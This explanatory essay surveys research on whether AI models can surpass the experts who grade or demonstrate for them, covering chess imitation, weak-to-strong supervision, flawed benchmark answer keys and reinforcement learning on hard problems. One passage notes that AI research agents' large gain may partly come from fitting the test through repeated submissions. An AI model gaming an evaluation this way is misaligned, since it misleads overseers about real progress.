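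In medicine, a model can quickly reach the level of the experts who mark it. In May 2025 OpenAI released *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 doctors wrote marking criteria. OpenAI also asked doctors to write ideal replies, in some cases starting from a model's answer. The doctors improved on answers from September 2024 models, but their changes to answers from April 2025 models no longer raised the score. At least by this measure, these doctors' edits had stopped producing better examples in about seven months.

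Doctors also wrote the scoring criteria, so a model that made a better decision for a reason no doctor had listed would get no credit for it. Following patients would show whether the model's advice was better, but patients take months or years to recover or fall ill, and many do so whatever advice they receive.

Even questions with short, definite answers are hard to mark at this level. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists, with an answer key for automatic marking. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the written chemistry and biology questions using human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves, and found that experts disputed about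 18%.

A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), covered the whole exam. It passed 641 questions unchanged and repaired 1,170, though not every repair changed the answer. The other 689, more than a quarter of the exam, remained uncertain. These errors occurred partly because checking takes so much time. FutureHouse noted that the original reviewers didn't have to verify an author's full reasoning if it would take more than five minutes.

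The exam's makers also let errors through by keeping questions that leading models got wrong according to the answer key. Suppose 100 questions are submitted, 5 of them have a wrong answer in the key, and a model knows the right answer to 80% of the others. The model is marked wrong on all 5 faulty questions and on 19 of the good ones, so faulty questions rise from 5% of those submitted to 21% of those kept. Any test that keeps only questions the best models fail will collect errors this way, and the problem gets worse as the models improve.

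If 18% of the answers in an expert-written key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 82%, and a model that has learned to repeat the experts' mistakes can score higher. Training on the same key would reward the model for repeating those mistakes. By contrast, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs can confirm a proof that no person could have written.

However, markers can judge some answers beyond their own level. FutureHouse's agent helped people find errors that the authors and reviewers had missed, and checking a cited source is much easier than answering a question from memory. A model's explanation of its reasoning can also alert an expert to something they hadn't considered. These aids work best when an answer consists of claims that someone can check one by one, and help less with a judgement about which line of research will matter in ten years.

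John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, thinks that deciding what we want will be the last part of the work left to people. In the podcast that 张 covered, he said that AI companies need large teams for the later stages of training because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. Yet he expects AI to surpass the best experts at all cognitive work on a computer in three or four years. When asked why an explosion in AI progress might not happen by 2036, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that models might excel on every benchmark but have little effect on the world because of a gap between simulation and reality.

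### Tasks limited by chance

More or better feedback wouldn't help if there were nothing left to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is unusual in leaving so much room to improve on the best human players. They think trained people are already close to the limit set by chance in many other tasks. They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained forecasters at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the forecasters worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

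The standard score for forecasts shows how such a limit works. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the real chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a score of 0.21, while someone who says 60% expects 0.22. Even a superhuman forecaster could improve on that 0.22 by only 0.01.

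The "real chance" depends on what the forecaster can find out, though. A candidate may seem to have a 70% chance of winning to someone who has read the polls, and a 95% chance to someone who also knows what undecided voters will do. A model that read every local newspaper, or noticed a pattern that people had missed, could have a lower minimum error than human forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to show that trained people already use nearly all the useful information available, which is harder than showing that chance plays a role.

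ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters, adjusts scores for question difficulty, and lower scores are better. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

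Those figures are over a year old, and models have changed a lot since then. The figures showed no plateau even at the time. They also can't settle the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected models to come close to trained people and only doubted that they would get far past them. The trend becomes informative once models match trained people. If models improved steadily to about 0.08 and then stopped, that would be consistent with the limit, while a score of 0.05 on the same kind of questions would show that superforecasters had been far from it.

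Forecasting is a good test case because every question eventually has an answer. Models can also practise on past events if the developer makes sure they haven't seen the results. Persuasion gives quicker feedback, since a developer can see at once whether someone agreed to do something. A plateau in either task would be hard to attribute to a shortage of data.

Narayanan gives running a company as an example of a different limit. Success means doing better than competitors, so if every company can use the same AI, it gives none of them an advantage. That limits the profit an AI can earn, but not its skill. Cotra points out that people who tried to run a company without AI might no longer be able to compete.

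In most work, a plateau could come from either missing feedback or a limit in the task. To find out which, a developer could train two copies of the same model to give medical advice, for example, one on doctors' ratings of the advice and the other on what happened to the patients. If the copy trained on patient outcomes surpassed doctors while the other only matched them, missing feedback would explain the plateau. If both only matched doctors, and many more patient records made no difference, a limit in the task would be more likely.

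The model might also have stopped improving because it couldn't learn any more from the records. Averaging its forecasts with a doctor's gives a partial check. If the real chance is 70%, forecasts of 60% from the model and 80% from the doctor each have an avoidable squared error of 0.01, and their average has none. So if the average reliably beats both, neither had reached the limit. Failure to beat them is weaker evidence that they had reached it, because they may share the same mistake.

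Comparing many models would help show whether chance or missing feedback is what limits their scores. Chance sets the same limit for everyone with the same information, so models should all stop improving at about the same score, regardless of their design, training or size. If missing feedback is the cause, models should stop at different scores, and those that have learned from the most real outcomes should score highest.

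## Whether a model can outperform the people it imitates

A model that only copies people seems even more limited than one that learns from experts' marks, since it shouldn't be able to outperform the people it copies. If so, a model could surpass the best living person only through practice, and where practice wasn't possible, the shortage of top-level examples would determine how good it could get.

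The case for this limit is a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose k chess players each supply an equal share of the moves in a collection, and a model learns to predict those moves perfectly. If a third of the players would move the knight in some position, the model gives that move a probability of a third. When it picks moves with those probabilities, it plays as though a randomly chosen player made each move. If R₁ to R_k are the average scores that the players' moves would earn, the model's own average is

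R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

If a model performs at the average level of the players it imitates, at least one of them does as well as the model or better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Transcendence* for a model with unlimited data, assuming that every player faces the same positions. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained only by imitation outperforms everyone it imitates, and they showed that a small change in how the model picks its moves can make this possible.

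The change lowers a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks moves in proportion to their probabilities. Close to 0, it almost always plays the likeliest move. The usual formula replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If four moves have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the first move's chance rises to 57% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99.7% at 0.1.

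### Chess models that beat their demonstrators

Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from a Lichess archive of about a billion. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the written record of a game, one character at a time. The researchers gave the models no board, rules or player ratings. To rate the models, they had each one play 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

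At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper also gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. Even at 1450, the 1000 model would be rated 450 points above the best players in its data and would be expected to score about 93% of the points against them. Neither model outperformed the best players in its data at temperature 1, and the 1500 model didn't do so at any temperature.

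Low temperature helped mainly by preventing occasional large mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the 1000 model and used Stockfish to compare the model's moves with those it might have played at temperature 1. The low setting improved the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time at the low setting, compared with 23% at temperature 1.

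They think the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from made mistakes that were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who often slips, whereas a player rated 1500 may lack knowledge that one rated 2000 has. To check, they measured how much the players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. As they expected, choices varied most in the 1000 set and least in the 1500 set. But most middlegame positions are unique, so this measure mainly covers openings and endgames. Stronger players may agree more in openings simply because they have learned the same good moves.

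All three models may instead have ended up near 1500 because a network of that size, working out the board from text, couldn't play any better. Training the same network on games by players rated 2000 would help settle this. Some evidence suggests that the players matter too. In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) note that Maia 1, an imitation model with a different design, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500. That is roughly the average rating on Lichess, so these models outplayed everyone they learned from but stayed far below expert level.

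### When mistakes cancel

Zhang and Malach compare the low-temperature model to a beginner who plays whichever move is most popular with a large audience of weak players. Each of these players blunders occasionally, but they rarely blunder at the same time.

In a position with four plausible moves, only one of which is right, 40% of players might choose the right move while the rest divide evenly among the three wrong ones, giving each 20%. A model that always plays the most likely move will then get it right, even though most players don't. But if 50% of players fall for the same trap, 40% choose the right move and 10% choose something else, the most likely move is wrong and the model will play it every time. Low temperature therefore removes mistakes that differ from player to player but makes shared mistakes more frequent.

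The number of players also matters. In the first position, a vote among three players picks the right move only 45% of the time, with ties broken at random, while a vote among 100 picks it about 99% of the time. There are too few players at the very top for a vote that large.

A model can partly make up for this by learning from many similar positions in one player's games. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single demonstrator is enough if that person's mistakes are random. Suppose someone finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks at random from 20 legal moves, including the best one. They will play the best move 52.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, so a model that plays the most likely move will always be right. This doesn't work for habitual mistakes, because a player who misjudges a certain kind of endgame will do so in every example.

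Top players also have fewer random mistakes to remove. Suppose an ordinary player makes a losing mistake on one move in 20 and a top player on one in 400, and that imitation removes 90% of these mistakes. Over 40 moves, the ordinary player's chance of avoiding every such mistake rises from 13% to 82%, but the top player's rises only from 90% to 99%. These rates are invented, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on top players. Such a model would probably play like the best person on an unusually good day. How far that would close the gap to Stockfish depends on how much of the engine's lead comes from humans' random mistakes rather than from moves that no human would consider.

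Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that removing noise is not evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond human experts.

### Choosing experts and combining what they know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, add two other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. It can rely on different experts for different questions, or combine pieces of knowledge that are spread across several experts. To test all three ways, they invented facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on text written as if by those experts.

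The first experiment tested noise removal. Each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. A model trained on their text answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was only about as accurate as the individual experts.

Choosing experts works even if people outside a field share the same misconceptions, provided that those who know a subject write more about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each gets 60% on an even mixture. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time on both subjects. It beats both experts overall at the same temperature. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when everyone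 contributes equally to every topic.

In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Combining different experts' knowledge was harder. A question might ask where a book's author was born, when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows the author's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the separate facts, plus 80,000 examples of two-step answers that a single expert could have given. On questions that needed two experts, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the training text raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step then became a question that some expert could answer.

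These three routes differ in whether they could make a model better than the best person at each part of a task. Choosing experts can't do this. In the example, the model still does worse than the lawyer on law, and perfect selection would only make it as good as the lawyer. Similarly, an athlete who ran like the best sprinter and threw like the best thrower could win every decathlon without breaking a record in any event. Much of what makes chatbots seem superhuman may be this kind of breadth.

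Removing noise could take a model past the best person on every part of a task, but only by as much as that person loses through random mistakes. Combining knowledge could produce answers that no one had, as long as the data contained all the knowledge needed. This helps most in research, where a result may depend on two distant fields, and less in a task that the best person already understands completely. Abreu and colleagues leave out a fourth possibility, discovering a skill that none of the demonstrators has. Self-play did this in Go, but nothing in their experiments suggests that imitation can.

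### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Lichess ratings let Zhang and colleagues sort players by strength. Most collections of human work have no such ratings, so a developer who wants to copy the best contributors first has to identify who they are.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to do this for control tasks. The method assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour, in unknown proportions. If one person acts well 80% of the time and another 20%, and both supply equal amounts of data, a purely good action is four times as likely to come from the first. A program trained to predict who performed each action therefore also learns to separate the two kinds of behaviour, but it can't determine which kind is good, so an expert has to answer at least one question. The agent then practises, using the program's estimates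 as its score.

The method did about as well as methods that learned only from the good actions, even when every demonstrator acted well just 5% to 15% of the time. It can greatly outperform its demonstrators, but it is still designed to reproduce behaviour that they sometimes show. It also assumes that experts differ only in how often they act well, whereas real experts often have different strengths.

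Another option is to help people give better demonstrations. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) studied three tasks at which people operating a robot remotely succeeded at most 10% of the time, such as moving a plate of loose tomatoes without spilling any. An AI coding agent wrote software that blocked or softened risky commands, for instance by limiting how far the plate could tilt. With this software, operators succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. Robots trained on these demonstrations then succeeded 60% to 70% of the time without an operator, while the same software corrected their commands. The robots were thus more reliable than unaided operators, though much of the improvement was due to the software.

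### Abilities that nobody demonstrated

Predicting text takes some skills that the people who wrote it don't demonstrate. For example, a model that can guess a blogger's sex from the first part of a post will predict the rest a little better, even though the blogger doesn't show readers how to make that guess.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. The models got 80% right, while five human annotators averaged about 60% on a sample of the same test. The task is narrow and the group of people is small, but the result shows that a model can learn from human text an ability that ordinary people largely lack.

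Human labels failed to bring out this ability. The annotators were right on only 54% of the examples they labelled for the model, barely better than chance, and a model prompted with those labels scored well below 80%. Wen and colleagues instead had the model search for a set of answers that were consistent and easy to predict from each other, then trained it on that set. The method depends on the model already having a suitable concept. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing.

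### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers at OpenAI had already studied how far poor labels can bring out a model's ability. In 2023 they wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, so they let a small model stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

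(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Student models nearly always beat the weaker models that supervised them. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered around half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidently disagreeing with the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when supervisor and student were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

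The result doesn't show that a student can learn abilities that appear nowhere in its training data. GPT-4 had been trained on a huge amount of text by people who were much better at these tasks than the small supervisor. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their test too easy, since a model supervised by the best humans would have no text by anyone better to learn from.

Later work supports the view that the student surpasses its supervisor mainly by using its own knowledge. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two families of open models. The models could surpass their supervisors only after enough pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a mathematical analysis by Moniri and Hassani (2025), describes how this can happen.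 The student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and relies on its broader pretraining for hard ones that the supervisor can't represent.

The difference between random and shared mistakes also matters when a student model learns from a supervisor. In the simplified setting of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student filters out its supervisor's random errors, but its performance is limited by whatever the supervisor is structurally unable to represent. Yao and colleagues' theory likewise predicts that a student improves at first, then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

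Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and training, they would expect the student to copy the supervisor perfectly and perform no better. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore advises against training a strong model for too long on weak labels.

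The gains can disappear when the supervisor labels unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a supervisor trained on clean photographs to label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. The researchers got better results by using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a related remedy, in which a program learns to recognise when a supervisor's label is likely to be right.

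Better methods may recover much more of the gap. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on small models and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 97% in five days. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of that gain may come from fitting the test. One of their ideas also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the best ideas on a production version of Claude, it improved the score by half a point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Even recovering the whole gap would only bring the student up to the level it could reach if trained on correct answers.

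### Copying a superhuman teacher

A model that learns by imitation can reach a much higher level if its teacher is better than any human. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million ordinary Lichess games and discarded the players' choices. For every legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after it. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of the engine about 24 years to produce. They trained transformers to predict these estimates without any search. To play, a transformer rated each legal move and chose the one it rated highest.

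The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs. Leela's value network, which judges positions, learned from self-play.

| Program | Search during play? | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, the teacher | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Transformer with 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Leela's value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
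| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest transformer earned a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. That rating isn't comparable with those in the table because the opponents were different. The transformer would score only about 9 points in 100 games against its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that the method could beat its teacher by much, and they aren't sure that more scale would close the remaining gap.

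Even the smallest of these transformers played far better than Zhang and colleagues' models, although it had less than a fifth as many parameters. It had the advantage of being given the board position directly, but the result makes it unlikely that size alone kept the earlier models near 1500.

The largest transformer also passed the skill levels where human examples become scarce, because Stockfish supplied as many expert judgements about difficult positions as about easy ones. This suggests that imitation slows near the top of human skill because good examples are scarce, not because the skill is harder to copy. Ruoss and colleagues also found that the amount of data mattered within their own experiment. A small transformer trained to predict only Stockfish's best move solved 66% of a set of puzzles, while one trained to predict Stockfish's estimates for every move solved 83%. Most of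 the difference disappeared when they gave both the same amount of data.

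## Whether training reaches problems harder than those it contains

Most fields have nothing like Stockfish to label hard examples, and most problems with known answers are ones that ordinary competent people can solve. The shortage of top-level examples would matter much less if training on those problems also made a model better at harder ones.

### Easy questions as training data

Easy examples can be nearly as useful as hard ones, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found. They gave language models either easy or hard questions with the answers, then tested them only on hard questions. The material ranged from third-grade science to college mathematics and physics. They measured the benefit of easy data as

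(easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is the model's accuracy on the hard test after it has seen easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model gets 50% right with no examples, 58% with hard ones and 56% with easy ones, the easy examples have provided three quarters of the benefit.

Easy data usually provided 70% to 100% of the benefit. The main experiments needed only eight to ten easy examples in the prompt or 160 easy training questions. This share fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples provided 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples provided 57%.

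Easy data can even be the better choice for a developer with a limited budget. In experiments that assumed a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy examples gave better results on the hard test more often than not. Easy data also did better in one test when 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. An error rate of 20% is realistic for very hard questions, as the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam show.

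Ten school questions can't teach anyone college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and don't conclude that it learns entirely new skills. Their results suggest that developers need few hard examples after pretraining, but the model may still need hard material during pretraining.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

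Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less hopeful conclusion. They collected the answers that thousands of language models had given to questions in six datasets, and used them to estimate the ability θ of each model and the difficulty β of each question. The probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with the question in place of the opposing player. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine.

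Training helped mostly with questions of similar difficulty. A model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, did well on the next few tenths but poorly on the harder half. On questions much easier or much harder than those it was trained on, a model sometimes did worse than it had before training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

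The two studies define difficulty differently. Six of Hase and colleagues' seven measures reflect what makes a question hard for people, such as its school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues used only the models' results, and found that difficulty measured this way was only weakly related to most human measures. The highest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one mathematics dataset. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in another mathematics dataset, but −0.08 in the first.

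Kordi and colleagues suggest that this explains the disagreement. A set of college questions may include many that models find easy, so a model trained on school questions could do well on the set without solving anything harder than it was trained on. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their one model-based measure of difficulty.

The studies also make different comparisons. In the example above, Hase and colleagues would report that easy data provided 75% of the benefit, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 6 points over the model without training. Both could be right if training on hard examples also helps only a little.

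For the supply of examples, difficulty should be defined by what people find hard, because few people can demonstrate how to solve such problems. By that definition, models trained on easy problems do well on harder ones. Defining difficulty by a model's own performance is better for judging whether the model can exceed its present ability, and by that definition training seems to help only with slightly harder problems. Neither study could include problems beyond the best experts, since researchers need to know the right answers to score a test.

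### Contest problems in four tiers

A study of one mathematics contest shows how the benefit of extra training examples changes with problem difficulty. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high school students, into four tiers by how well several models did on them. They then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on different numbers of correct solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The last row of the table shows a public model that other developers also trained from Qwen2.5-32B.

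| Example solutions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| 500 | 97% | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 93% | 28% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 91% | 48% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 97% | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| About 1 million | 100% | 98% | 65% | 0% |

A thousand examples were enough for the medium tier, and the branch of mathematics they came from hardly mattered. Models trained only on algebra, only on geometry or only on logic puzzles all scored 88% to 93% on medium problems. Training on short solutions worked less well, as did training on solutions from a Gemini model with a different style. The model was apparently learning to reason at length and check its work, using mathematics it already knew.

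In the hard tier, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. These problems have several steps, and a model has to get all of them right. On one geometry problem, a model trained on about 800 examples attempted the four steps separately and succeeded 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 19% chance of solving the whole problem, and the model solved it in one attempt out of eight.

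More examples did not improve results on the top tier. In one of its problems, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The simplest method is to go through the cases by number of blue corners. R1 kept trying a more complicated counting method that works on many similar problems.

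The zeros are not very striking, because the top tier has only four problems, and Sun and colleagues put them there because models almost always failed them. The example solutions came from R1, which solved these problems in only 3 of 32 attempts, so models trained on them were unlikely to learn a method that R1 rarely found. A model that could run Python code succeeded in 8 of 32 attempts. AI has since solved problems that no mathematician had solved, so the top tier was a limit of those models and that training.

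### When every attempt fails

RL needs no worked solutions, but some of the model's attempts have to succeed. In GRPO, a widely used form of RL for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to

(r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If every attempt fails, r and m are both 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

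How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. If the pass rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n.

| Pass rate | Chance that 16 attempts all fail | Chance that 256 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | almost none |
| 1% | 85% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97% |

A rare success has a strong effect on training. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, the formula gives it a weight of about 3.9, compared with −0.26 for each failure. The model can therefore still learn from a problem with a pass rate of 0.1%, but only from about one group in 63. If the pass rate is exactly zero, no number of attempts will help.

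Many training problems are in this difficult range. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, 32 attempts at each problem in a popular set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model solved fewer than half of the problems. To save computation, some training systems discard problems that the model fails on every attempt, including those it most needs to learn.

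### What reinforcement learning adds

If RL can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, it may add no new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some tests, before and after RL. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

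In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on single attempts at the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, but the share of these problems that it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On new problems from the same collection, that share fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

Both results can be true because RL reinforces what already works. Suppose a model has a 5% pass rate on each of two problems. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the first pass rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%, but the model can solve only one of the problems.

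Some of the original model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

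The researchers think language models differ from AlphaGo Zero because there are far too many possible texts for a model to start from random attempts. Pretraining makes useful attempts likely enough for RL to begin, but it also makes unfamiliar kinds of solution very unlikely, so the model rarely produces one for RL to reward. In their tests, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts.

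ProRL, another 2025 project, supports the opposite view. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarize this side of the debate as finding that longer, carefully controlled RL can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues' results don't rule this out, since their runs lasted at most 450 training steps, and they left open whether a model given much more RL would eventually overtake the original. In their experiments, increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 during training helped a little.

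The line between new ability and greater reliability is also less clear than the debate implies. If a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so any realistic test will count the problem as beyond it. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time without learning any new step. Yue and colleagues' measurements suggest that the RL they tested seldom produced such gains, but they are possible in principle.

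### Hints and partial solutions

Much of the work in 2026 has tried to turn problems that a model always fails into problems that it sometimes solves. Qu and colleagues did this by giving the model the beginning of a human solution. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 128 attempts, and looked for the shortest opening that let it solve each one at least once. They then trained the model on each problem both with and without this opening. When given the opening, the model had to continue from the human text but not imitate it.

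The table shows how often single attempts succeeded after different kinds of training. HMMT is a hard student contest whose problems were not part of the training.

| Training | Hard practice problems | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 29.1% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 24.5% |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| RL on hard problems with partial solutions | 15.5% | 37.8% |
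| RL on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 37.0% |
| RL on both, with partial solutions for the hard ones | 14.0% | 40.5% |

Ordinary RL worked better on the hard problems than the zero-success rule would suggest, partly because 128 failures don't prove that a pass rate is zero. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and the model did solve some of the selected problems when the researchers retested it before training. Partial solutions still helped, raising the share of hard problems solved with 16 attempts each from 33% to 43%.

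Adding easy problems greatly reduced progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues explain that RL tends to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, and the resulting changes can interfere with learning on other problems. Yet the same easy problems raised the HMMT score from 31% to 37%. The untrained model could already solve 29% of that contest, so the contest was much closer in difficulty to the easy problems than to the hard ones. This fits Kordi and colleagues' finding, for a different kind of training, that training helps most on problems similar in difficulty to the training problems.

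Qu and colleagues think practice with hints helps the model solve problems without them because it often goes back over the given steps in its own words, and so learns to reach them from the original problem. When they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the hint, it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them.

*Teach to Learn* (2026) warns of this danger in general, since even an effective hint can train a model to solve problems with hints rather than alone. Developers can reduce it in several ways. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a large model from the Chinese company Baidu, describes giving the model partial outlines of the reasoning on hard problems, then revealing less as it improves. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only when every attempt in a group fails. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*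 (2026), a second model learns to write hints after seeing a failed attempt and a correct solution. The second model's score depends partly on whether the benefit of a hint carries over to attempts at the same problem without it.

Training with hints or partial solutions requires that a person or a stronger model has already solved the practice problems. In *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, a stronger model solves each hard problem and then writes a hint that doesn't contain the answer. The method keeps only the stronger model's correct solutions, so it can't help with a problem that the stronger model also fails. Likewise, methods that provide the opening of a human solution can't do so for a problem that no human has solved. These methods can still bring a model closer to the best available solver, and perhaps past it on other problems.

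However, they need far fewer examples than imitation does. Cai and colleagues first identify the problems a model can't solve in 256 attempts. They train it on a stronger teacher's solutions to just 20 problems near that limit, then use RL on a wider selection, and repeat the process three times. Across five small models, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary RL lowered it by half a point, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The gain can't be credited to RL alone, because the teacher supplied something new, but even a few top experts could write the 60 or so solutions used for each model.

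### Practice without a better solver

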